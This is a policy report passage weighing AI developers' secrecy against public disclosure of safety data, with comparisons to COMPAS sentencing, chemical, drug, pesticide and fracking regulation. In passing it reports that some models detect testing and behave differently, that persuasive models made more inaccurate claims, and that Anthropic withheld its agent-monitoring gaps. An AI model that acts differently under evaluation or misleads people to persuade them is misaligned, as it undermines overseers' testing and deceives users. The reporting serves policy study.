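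Weaknesses in a developer's own defenses raise a similar problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted gaps in the system that monitors its AI agents but removed some specifics from the public version. Unusually, it wanted to keep these details from AI models as well as human attackers, so it sought to keep them out of search results and the text that future models would learn from.

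Security does not justify withholding all information about a subject. In the transparency index, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all. Anthropic and Google both published enough to earn the index's point for this, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

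### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

Companies often give both reasons at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, without saying which applies to which fact. One test is whether the company would show the item to a cleared official, meaning a government employee vetted to handle secrets. If the danger comes from publication, showing the item to such an official in confidence should be fairly safe. A company that still refuses probably has another motive, such as fear of a lawsuit or a delayed release. It may also doubt that the government can keep the secret, which is reasonable, since hackers break into government systems too.

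Officials don't sell AI models, so a company could show them even a purely commercial secret. Its willingness to show them the item therefore proves less than a refusal does. Another test is whether the item would help someone who had no hope of building a competing model. A method for getting past a model's safeguards would help such a person. Knowing the size of GPT-4 would not, so by this test OpenAI's reason for withholding it looks commercial, which fits what Sutskever told Kahn.

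The commercial and security reasons for keeping training methods secret are hard to separate. Only an organization with a great deal of money and computing power can use these methods, and that organization may be a foreign company with ties to its country's military.

How a company guards information internally is also evidence of how sensitive it is. Former OpenAI employees complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many sensitive projects, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the weights, elsewhere under strict controls. A company that lets most of its staff read a document will struggle to argue that the document is too dangerous to show a regulator, although lax protection would not prove that the information is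 harmless.

Developers do show some of their secrets to outsiders. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government has also asked developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish the assessment's details, so officials may learn that a model is dangerous while the public doesn't even know what they looked for.

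### Why testing a model reveals less than testing a drink

If a laboratory finds no lead in a few bottles of cola, the rest of the batch is probably free of lead too, but a few answers from a frontier model are a much poorer sample. The model can respond to an unlimited variety of requests, and a small change in wording may change the result. Help Net Security notes that the history of a conversation also affects the output, which makes failures harder to reproduce. A thousand safe answers are therefore weak evidence that the model will handle an unusual, untested request safely. The developer can also change the model or its filters after the test, and some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

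Published scores may overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions during training and memorized the answers. No company in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without the data.

Specialists distinguish several levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the replies. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the network's internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a further kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions of the model without the usual refusals. A tester needs such a version to learn what a thief could do with the weights. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had rarely or never received training data, model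 internals or even basic documentation of how developers trained and released their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

Black-box testing is still useful because outsiders can show that a model gives dangerous answers, even if they can't show that it never will. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own staff have the deepest access, but users and independent researchers often see behavior that does not appear in controlled tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that more data or computing power might make up for some missing access. For example, an evaluator who can't see inside a model could ask for the resources to run many more tests. However, outsiders can't test a model that the developer hasn't released.

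### Copying, spying and hidden risk

Companies have good reason to fear copying, because even ordinary paid access lets a rival collect a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper model, a technique called distillation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* also lists research that used such access to work out a model's characteristics, recover some of its training data or get past its safeguards. Companies can find it hard to tell an honest tester from a copier, since both may send thousands of requests. A developer that gives more access than its competitors therefore takes a risk that they avoid.

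Foreign spying is also a threat. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations event that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that companies like his were almost certainly targets. The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2023, the year OpenAI declined to publish the main facts about GPT-4, a hacker broke into the company and took details about the model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only message channels that were open to all its staff.

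Secrecy seems to give companies only a short lead. Mozilla cites an estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. A developer could answer that four months matters a lot when models improve this quickly, and that the gap would be even smaller if it published its methods. Both points are plausible, but neither is a reason to withhold the results of safety tests.

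Some companies have published safety test results late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published information about safety testing, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it had done any. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives this example and notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The article argues that if a company finds its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. They could prepare defenses without anyone publishing the routes. One reader replied that everybody wants transparency without leaks to hostile states, and that the hard part is designing a practical way to get it.

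Anthropic's recent risk reports are much fuller than these examples, but they also show how hard it is for outsiders to judge a secret. In the contents of the February 2026 report, the entry just above a section on protecting model weights reads only "Appendix redacted". In the August report, Anthropic blacked out an entire incident. Its own model, Claude, reviewed the report at the company's request and called the incident one of the most informative about alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Claude was not an independent reviewer, but few others had seen the passage. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published them.

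In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

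## What makes a technology the public's business?

People who complain about the gaps in Anthropic's risk report assume the risks are partly their business, even if they have never bought anything from the company. Few of them would say the same about the flavorings in a cola. Philosophers have argued for about a century over when other people's dealings become everyone's concern, and their answers help explain the difference.

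### Dewey's public

The American philosopher John Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, begins with two people talking. Their conversation is private if the results affect only the two of them, but it becomes a public matter if they are merchants planning to monopolize a market, because it then affects many people who took no part in it. Dewey defines the public as everyone so seriously affected by other people's transactions that somebody has to look after the effects systematically. Officials do this on the public's behalf.

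One of his examples is the blood feud. Getting even for an injury was once the injured person's own affair. But friends and relatives joined in on both sides, and feuds could last for generations, harming whole families. The people affected formed a public and set up ways to settle quarrels before they spread.

In Dewey's view, a private company's product can be the public's business if its consequences spread far enough. This does not imply that the company has done anything wrong. Dewey pointed out that private business often serves the community and that governments wage destructive wars.

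Dewey thought secrecy could stop a public from forming, because people cannot organize against effects they don't know about. He wrote that there can be "no public without full publicity in respect to all consequences which concern ...". He was not writing about trade secrets, but his demand fits safety data much better than know-how, because it is about consequences. A cola company would have to reveal what its drink does to people, but not necessarily the recipe.

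### A say for those affected

Democratic theorists have a related idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains that the idea is appealing because people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

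The principle is hard to use for deciding who gets a vote. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the outcome depends partly on who votes. He concluded that a consistent version of the principle has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everybody. In a later article, *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepted that an ideal democracy could give the vote to an unlimited range of people, but argued that it would still need limits on what they could decide.

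A company's choice of product, such as Coca-Cola's choice of flavorings, is not a collective decision in the usual sense, and nobody proposes putting it to a worldwide vote. But people whom a product might seriously harm still need enough information to protect themselves, object, or ask officials to act.

The philosopher Sissela Bok did not think secrecy was wrong in itself. In her book *Secrets*, published in the early 1980s, she wrote that, unlike lies, secrets do not always need a justification, in a passage reproduced in Lee's *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*. In another passage, reproduced in Lee's *Bok: Control Over Secrecy*, she argued that people need some control over secrecy to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. But she rejected full control because it would ignore the people a secret might injure.

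That defense applies less well to companies than to individuals. A company has property and plans to protect, but no private self for exposure to harm. According to the Kirkus review of *Secrets*, Bok found in her chapters on corporate, scientific and state secrecy that institutions suppressed a great deal of information without adequate justification, though she also accepted limits on the public's "right to know".

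Caulfield (2021), in *None of Your Business Ethics*, is more sympathetic to companies. He argues that secrecy is morally neutral and that companies have a wide moral privilege to keep secrets. In his main example, managers have no duty to publish salaries if they can prevent pay discrimination without doing so. But he separates a company's moral duty to disclose from what a regulator may sensibly require, and he thinks transparency works better for regulating others than for self-regulation. Even on his view, then, a law could require disclosure that a company had no prior moral duty to make.

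### Six factors

The product checklist below is this report's own. It draws on the arguments of these writers, none of whom offers such a list, and on the features that make Coca-Cola's secret tolerable. It has no legal standing.

1. Does the product harm people who did not buy it? This is Dewey's basic criterion, since a buyer at least took part in the transaction.
2. Can people opt out? Warren's worry about uncontrollable forces hardly applies to a drink that people can stop buying.
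3. How many people could one failure harm? Dewey was concerned with "extensive" consequences.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? He was also concerned with "enduring" ones.
5. Can outsiders detect the harm without the company's help? If they can't, the public may never learn that it has something to complain about.
6. Does the product influence political decisions? "The smoothest road to control of political conduct is by control of opinion," Dewey wrote. A product that sways voters or officials could also weaken the people who are supposed to deal with the other five problems.

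The fifth factor matters most for secrecy. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, imagine a music service with a secret algorithm for choosing songs. The algorithm may match songs to listeners' moods, or it may steer listeners away from musicians who are owed higher royalties. The company has at least as much reason to hide the second version as the first. A judge deciding whether the secret deserves protection can't tell which version the company uses until somebody analyzes the algorithm, and making that analysis public would destroy the secret.

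Judges and regulators can examine the algorithm in confidence, but Buccafusco and colleagues warn that they often lack the resources to do it well. Taxing secrecy would not help, because companies with something to hide would pay the tax as readily as others. Buccafusco and colleagues conclude that the most workable approach is to limit secrecy in particular contexts. The six factors can help identify those contexts.

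One severe problem may be enough to justify disclosure, so the factors do not add up to a score. Each factor supports disclosing only the information relevant to it. The ratings in this table are judgments, and those in the last column are the least certain.

| Factor | Cola recipe | Secret sentencing score | Social media ranking | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to non-buyers | Low | High: the state is the customer and the defendant bears the result | Moderate: it can affect people who don't use the platform | Potentially very high: victims of misuse may never have used it |
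| Opting out | Easy | Impossible for the defendant | Partial | Partial for the product, very hard for its wider effects |
| Scale | Usually one batch | Thousands of people, judged one at a time | Up to billions of users | Hundreds of millions of users, and possibly everyone |
| Reversibility | Good: the company can recall a batch | Poor: nobody can give back years in prison | Mixed: the company can change the ranking but can't rerun an election | Mixed to very poor: the developer can withdraw a model but not stolen weights |
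| Outside detection | Good for known poisons | Partial: outsiders can compare scores with later arrests | Poor without the company's data | Partial after release, very poor before |
| Political influence | Negligible | Low | Potentially high | Uncertain, possibly high |

The recipe raises little concern on any of the six criteria, which is why people tolerate it. The sentencing score does badly on most of them, even though it affects far fewer people than cola does.

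### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS is a computer program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use in 2012. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

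COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The report came with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person went to prison or for how long. The trial judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The sentence included six years of confinement.

Northpointe, the company that developed the program, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the facts about a defendant. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the man who developed COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing.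 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, and that he had seen the same report as the trial judge, who said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But it barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

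Checking the answers entered into COMPAS does not show how the program uses them. The defense's expert witness testified that the court did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, called the system a "black box" protected by trade secrecy. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful with a score, but cannot tell from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

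Without access to the formula, the news organization ProPublica analyzed scores from about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, and that white defendants were more often wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Cofone and Strandburg would use error patterns like these as a warning sign. A company can publish its error rates for different groups without helping competitors much. If the rates look bad, it should have to explain them and, if necessary, disclose more.

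Even with error rates for thousands of people, Loomis could not have known whether his own score was wrong. His expert would have needed to see how the program weighed his answers, which is know-how. Coca-Cola's bottlers won an order for the drink's formula in a dispute over the price of syrup, while Loomis, who had years of freedom at stake, got a set of warnings for future defendants. The cases are not exactly parallel, because he asked for a new sentence rather than for the program's formula. But a confidential examination would have let his expert test the score without helping Northpointe's rivals.

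### A ranking system and a frontier model

A social media ranking system determines which posts each user sees and in what order. People who close their accounts still live among others whose news the system selects. Showing one person one post usually does little harm, but a slight preference for angry posts might do significant harm when repeated across a billion users.

Outsiders can see the posts on a social media platform but can't easily tell how a different ranking would change what people see or how they behave. The company can find out by giving different rankings to different groups of users. The public learned what Facebook's research had found about Instagram's effects on teenagers only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents to journalists in 2021. Such findings are safety data, and there is a strong case for disclosing them. The case is weaker for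 the exact ranking formula, which competitors could copy and spammers could exploit.

Whether a frontier model is the public's business depends on how it can be used. Hardly anyone else has a stake when it corrects the grammar in someone's email, but a model that can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers gives the patients a stake, even if they have never used AI. A developer therefore can't settle the matter by pointing to the millions of customers who use its model harmlessly, but its critics need evidence that the serious effects are real.

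### Evidence on political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion suggest that a short conversation can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

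The average effect was 9.4 percentage points on the agreement scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

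Training affected a model's persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training would add only about 1.6 points. A developer could therefore make its model noticeably more persuasive through a change that outsiders can't see, though they can measure the result once the model is on sale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that did this by randomly assigning people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

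These results do not show that AI has changed an election. The participants were paid, and the researchers measured their opinions on issues, not their votes. The researchers also doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot. More recently, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported effects on behavior, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that models can outperform skilled human persuaders. Together, the experiments give voters a reasonable claim to know whether a developer has tested its model's persuasiveness and what it found, but much less reason to demand the training method.

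### Evidence on biological risk

For public health, the most serious worry is that an AI model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of this risk in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

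The AI group did no better overall. Of its members, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did have higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

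The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into virus makers. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. A laboratory trial takes months, and developers have usually released a stronger model by the time the results appear. The developer's own tests may be the only evidence about a new model when it goes on sale, and people who might be exposed to a virus have an obvious interest in what those tests found.

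### A thousandfold difference

Disclosing safety data is worth more when the possible disaster is larger. Suppose a product has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, is $1 million a year. If disclosing safety data would reduce the chance by 5%, from 0.1% to 0.095%, disclosure is worth $50,000 a year. If the possible loss were $1 trillion instead, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and the same disclosure would be worth $50 million a year.

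Suppose also that disclosure costs the company $10 million a year in staff time and lost advantage over competitors. Disclosure can't be worthwhile for the first product, because even removing the risk completely would save only $1 million a year, but it is worthwhile for the second if it reduces the risk by more than 1%. A rule that would be wasteful for a soft drink could therefore be worthwhile for a technology that might cause a much larger disaster, even if both disasters were equally unlikely.

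The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. A company can't lose more than it owns. If the second company is worth $100 billion, a $1 trillion disaster would cost its owners at most $100 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $900 billion. For the owners, a 5% reduction in the risk is worth at most $5 million a year, which is half of what disclosure costs them. They would be better off financially keeping quiet, even though the benefit of disclosure to society as a whole is five times the cost. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the company, even if its managers are honest and calculate carefully.

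The figures also express deaths in dollars and leave out who would suffer. In practice, nobody knows the true values of the 1-in-1,000 or the 5%. The 5% could even be negative, since publishing the wrong details might increase the risk by helping an attacker.

### Does the test let in too much?

Nearly every product affects somebody other than its buyer. Cola bottles become litter, and taxpayers may help to pay for illnesses caused by sugar. Dewey held that the consequences must be important enough to need control, but people can disagree about which ones are. It helps to tie the public's claim to a particular effect rather than to the company as a whole. Litter may justify asking how many bottles Coca-Cola sells, but it does not justify asking what is in Merchandise 7X.

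The biology trial gives some support to another objection, that the worst AI risks are speculative. But the companies hold some of the evidence that could settle the matter. If the law required proof of serious harm before any disclosure, a company could avoid disclosure by not testing or by keeping the results to itself. Requiring too little evidence would also be a mistake, because anyone can invent a trillion-dollar disaster, and the expected-loss calculation would then support almost any demand.

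Asking for information in stages is a reasonable response to both problems. A developer could first disclose what it tested for and summarize the results, which would be little burden. A worrying result, or a failure to test for a plausible danger, would justify a closer, confidential review. Being able to imagine a disaster would not be enough to justify publishing know-how.

Critics can also say that a word like "societal" has no limit. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, argue that removing trade secret protection from whole areas of significant public interest would probably create uncertainty and cover too much, and would not work well. They would rather give third parties a role in AI transparency and have stewards act in the public interest. An official with a grudge against a company could also abuse the word by claiming a societal interest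 in its files. Dewey himself warned that people seek and exploit official power for its own sake.

Anyone who demands a company's information should have to name the harm and the people who would bear it, and explain how the information would help those people or someone acting for them. A request for a model's persuasion test results before an election can meet that standard, but the claim that AI affects society is too general to justify a request for the developer's entire training code.

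## How do other risky industries separate safety data from know-how?

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and pesticides have handled demands for company secrets for decades, because they can't judge a new compound without learning a lot about it. They usually publish what a product does to people and the environment, and keep secret how the company makes it. This is hard to apply, partly because companies mark much more as secret than the rule protects.

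### Health studies of American chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company that wants to make a new industrial chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The notice gives the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the manufacturing process and any test results the company has. The company may mark parts of it as confidential business information (CBI), a category that includes trade secrets.

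That label generally does not protect a health and safety study. The U.S. Code lets the EPA disclose such a study if the chemical is already on sale, or if the law requires testing or advance notice for it. An EPA definition that FindLaw reproduces covers any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, "including underlying data", so it includes the measurements as well as the conclusions.

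The rule has two exceptions that protect know-how. The EPA cannot release information that reveals how a company makes or processes a chemical, or what share of a mixture each ingredient makes up. If a study finds that a cleaning fluid burns skin, the public can read the finding, but each ingredient's share of the fluid stays secret.

The chemical's name is harder to classify. Readers can do little with a toxicity study if they don't know which substance it tested, but a rival may learn from the name which molecule to make. By 2012 the EPA had adopted a policy against keeping names secret in these studies. Industry lawyers objected in the trade journal Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012). The environmental law group Earthjustice (2012) argued that the Act protected information from a study only if it revealed a process or the proportions of a mixture. When Congress amended the Act in 2016,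 it kept both exceptions and added that they could cover a molecular structure that reveals the process. A company that hides a name must now supply a generic one that describes the structure as specifically as practicable.

The Act also gives some people access to information that the public can't see. A doctor treating someone who may have been exposed to a secret chemical can learn its identity by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the doctor gets the information first and does any paperwork later. The EPA must also disclose a secret when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, and it must not consider the cost to the company.

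### How much did companies over-claim?

For decades, companies had little reason to limit their confidentiality claims. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reports that companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70% of notices for new chemicals in 1979–1982, and in 92% by 1990. EDF thinks companies learned that unjustified claims had few consequences. In 2005 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported that companies claimed at least some information as confidential in about 95% of notices.

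The 95% figure does not prove abuse, since a notice for a new product could easily contain one real secret. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, concentrating on health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Because the EPA chose claims that looked doubtful, we can't infer how many of the rest were unjustified. But the withdrawals do show that weak claims survived mainly because the agency lacked the staff to question them.

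The EPA also generally couldn't share confidential material with the states, although a study in Illinois had found that the toxicity data helped identify dangerous substances for emergency plans.

The 2016 amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, made confidentiality claims harder to make. A company must now state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover it through reverse engineering. It must also justify many claims in writing. Within 90 days, the EPA must review claims that hide the identity of a chemical on the market and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. Claims for manufacturing processes, customers and the exact composition of mixtures are generally exempt from written justification, so the clearest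 kinds of know-how face a lighter burden.

According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency had reached decisions in 10,693 of the cases it received between June 2016 and April 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied every claim reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in about four in ten cases. This rate does not measure dishonesty, because a company can lose by justifying a real secret badly, and the EPA does not review every kind of claim. Still, a system that accepts such claims unchecked will probably hide a lot of information that the law does not protect.

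The reviews have also been slow. Richard Denison, then a scientist at EDF, complained that the first published set of decisions came three and a half years after the reform. Another 17,364 cases were still under review when the EPA compiled its figures.

Most confidentiality claims that need justification now expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, which it may do any number of times. The first claims began to expire on June 22, 2026, and National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026) counts 293 on the EPA's first list, which covered expirations through the end of July. In 2005, the industry told the GAO that it could accept such a rule if companies had at least five years before they had to renew.

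Expiry helps because companies now have to act to keep information secret, whereas previously it stayed secret until an official intervened. But EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that if the agency is late in sending its notice or deciding on an extension, the information stays confidential until it does so. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA is falling further behind on its legal deadlines and may lose funding. The agency has also delayed until May 2027 a rule requiring companies to submit health and safety studies, and it can't publish those studies until it receives them.

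Environmental groups are suing the EPA, partly because they believe it still hides health and safety studies. In December 2025 a court ordered the agency to give them 84 complete notices under a protective order. Mondaq's *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, which takes the industry's side, objects that the order went further than the case required and that the companies whose secrets were at stake had no part in negotiating its terms. The second objection is stronger, because in the Coca-Cola case the formula's owner could at least argue for its own protection.

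### European medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes much of what drug companies submit to show that a new medicine works and is safe. Under a 2014 policy, it releases clinical reports, which describe how a trial was designed, who took part, how well the medicine worked and what side effects appeared. The manufacturing section of the application stays confidential.

Before publication, the company proposes redactions and gives a reason for each. The EMA presumes that clinical reports contain little commercially confidential information, and it can reject a proposed redaction. The company also removes details that could identify patients. Readers must accept terms that forbid commercial use of the reports. The process takes a lot of staff time, and the EMA suspended publication for most medicines in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed publication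 in 2023.

Clinical reports are safety data, but they are also valuable to rivals. A trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a competitor might use the published results to seek approval for its own version. European law separately bars competitors from relying on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved, generally for eight years. The company can therefore keep much of the commercial benefit of its research even after doctors and patients have read the results. This protection does not bind regulators outside Europe, which is one reason companies still resist publication.

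PTC Therapeutics, which makes the Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, tried to keep secret an entire report on one of the drug's trials. Someone had asked the EMA for the report, and the agency had decided to release it with some passages blacked out, including batch numbers and details of how PTC measured the drug's concentration.

In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the European Union's highest court ruled that the European Medicines Agency did not have to presume that an entire clinical report was confidential. One of the court's own legal advisers had recommended the opposite result. Under the ruling, a company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages concerned and explain how releasing them would cause specific, reasonably foreseeable harm to its commercial interests. A regulator can check an objection to a particular paragraph much more easily than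 a claim that a report of several hundred pages is entirely secret.

### Pesticide studies

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished company studies that outside scientists could not examine, so they could not tell which agency had judged the evidence better.

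Several members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the cancer studies, and a researcher, Anthony Tweedale, asked for two toxicity studies. EFSA let the politicians see raw data and findings but withheld the sections that described the experimental methods and discussed the results. In March 2019 the EU's General Court overturned EFSA's refusals in both cases.

European law presumes that the public interest outweighs commercial interests when the requested information relates to emissions into the environment. EFSA argued that the studies concerned hazards rather than emissions. The court answered that farmers use glyphosate by releasing it into the environment, and that the public is entitled to know the possible effects of those releases as well as their size. The ruling is a legal version of the argument that a product becomes the public's business when it harms people who didn't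 buy it. It also covered the studies' methods, because readers needed them to judge the results.

A European law passed later in 2019 now requires EFSA to publish the studies behind an application without waiting for someone to ask. Companies can request secrecy only for listed kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes, and must justify the request.

American pesticide law also makes safety studies available, but it treats some test methods as know-how. It generally protects manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity of a pesticide's "inert" ingredients, and the details of methods for detecting or measuring those ingredients. An inert ingredient is one that is not there to kill the pest, but it may still harm people. The EPA can release the protected information if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. This law was the subject of Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the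 leading case on whether publishing a trade secret is a taking.

### Fracking fluids

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock. The fluid may contain toxic additives, and the well brings up large amounts of very salty water. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from federal rules on injecting chemicals near drinking water, so operators did not have to disclose what they used. Between 2010 and 2015, many states introduced their own disclosure rules.

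*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) describes the forms that fracking operators now submit, mostly to an online registry called FracFocus. A form gives the operator's name, the well's exact location, the dates of the work, the volume of water, and the name and concentration of each chemical. Every state allows trade secret exemptions. An operator that gets one still reports the amount of the chemical but leaves out its name and identification number.

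This is almost the reverse of the rule for food allergens, which reveals the name but not the quantity. People near a well who worry about their drinking water need the names most, because a laboratory has to know what to look for. An EPA study of about 39,000 forms from 2011 to early 2013 found that operators had withheld 11% of ingredient records, including at least one on more than 70% of forms. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu later examined about 96,000 forms submitted up to April 2015 and found that the share of withheld records had risen to 16.5%.

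Konschnik and Dayalu also found that operators that listed all the chemicals in the fluid together, without showing which branded additive each one came from, withheld information only about a quarter as often. A rival would struggle to reconstruct any one supplier's product from the combined list, but a resident could still see what had gone into the ground. The companies had presumably been protecting the connection between chemicals and products more than the chemicals' names, and changing the form made much of the secrecy unnecessary.

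### Did fracking disclosure make water cleaner?

Bonetti and colleagues used the state rules as a natural experiment. They collected 325,351 measurements of surface water from 16 states between 2006 and 2019, and data on 154,324 fracked wells. They looked at four substances that occur at high concentrations in fracking wastewater: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium.

The researchers compared watersheds with fracking to nearby watersheds without it, before and after each state's rule took effect. If concentrations fell by 12% in the first group and by 2% in the second, for example, they would estimate that disclosure reduced concentrations by about 10%. Because the states acted at different times, a national change in technology or oil prices is unlikely to explain the result.

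After disclosure became mandatory, combined concentrations fell by 14% compared with other watersheds in the same state, and by 9% compared with closer ones in the same river basin. Chloride, barium and strontium declined, but the change in bromide was not statistically significant. Earlier research found that pollution rises sharply 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. That rise was 22% smaller under the new rules. In four states with suitable records, the frequency of spills and similar incidents fell by about 5% to 6%.

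The improvement came mostly from more careful work, with only a small reduction in drilling. Bonetti and colleagues found no similar change in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, and no consistent change in pollution unrelated to fracking. They also found no evidence that states had acted in response to worsening water quality or rising protests. The states did not adopt the rules at random, so some doubt remains, but this is unusually good evidence for a disclosure law.

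The forms seem to have worked by helping people put pressure on operators. Local news coverage of fracking's environmental effects increased after the rules took effect, as did protests and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups. Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in states that made operators file sooner.

The study's evidence on trade secrets is weaker. Water quality improved somewhat more in states that made exemptions harder to get, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The salts in the study come mainly from deep underground, whatever recipe the operator uses, and changes in the toxicity of the fluids did not explain the cleaner water. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from telling people who was drilling, where and when. Operators reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but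 the study can't show whether naming the chemicals they withheld would have reduced pollution further.

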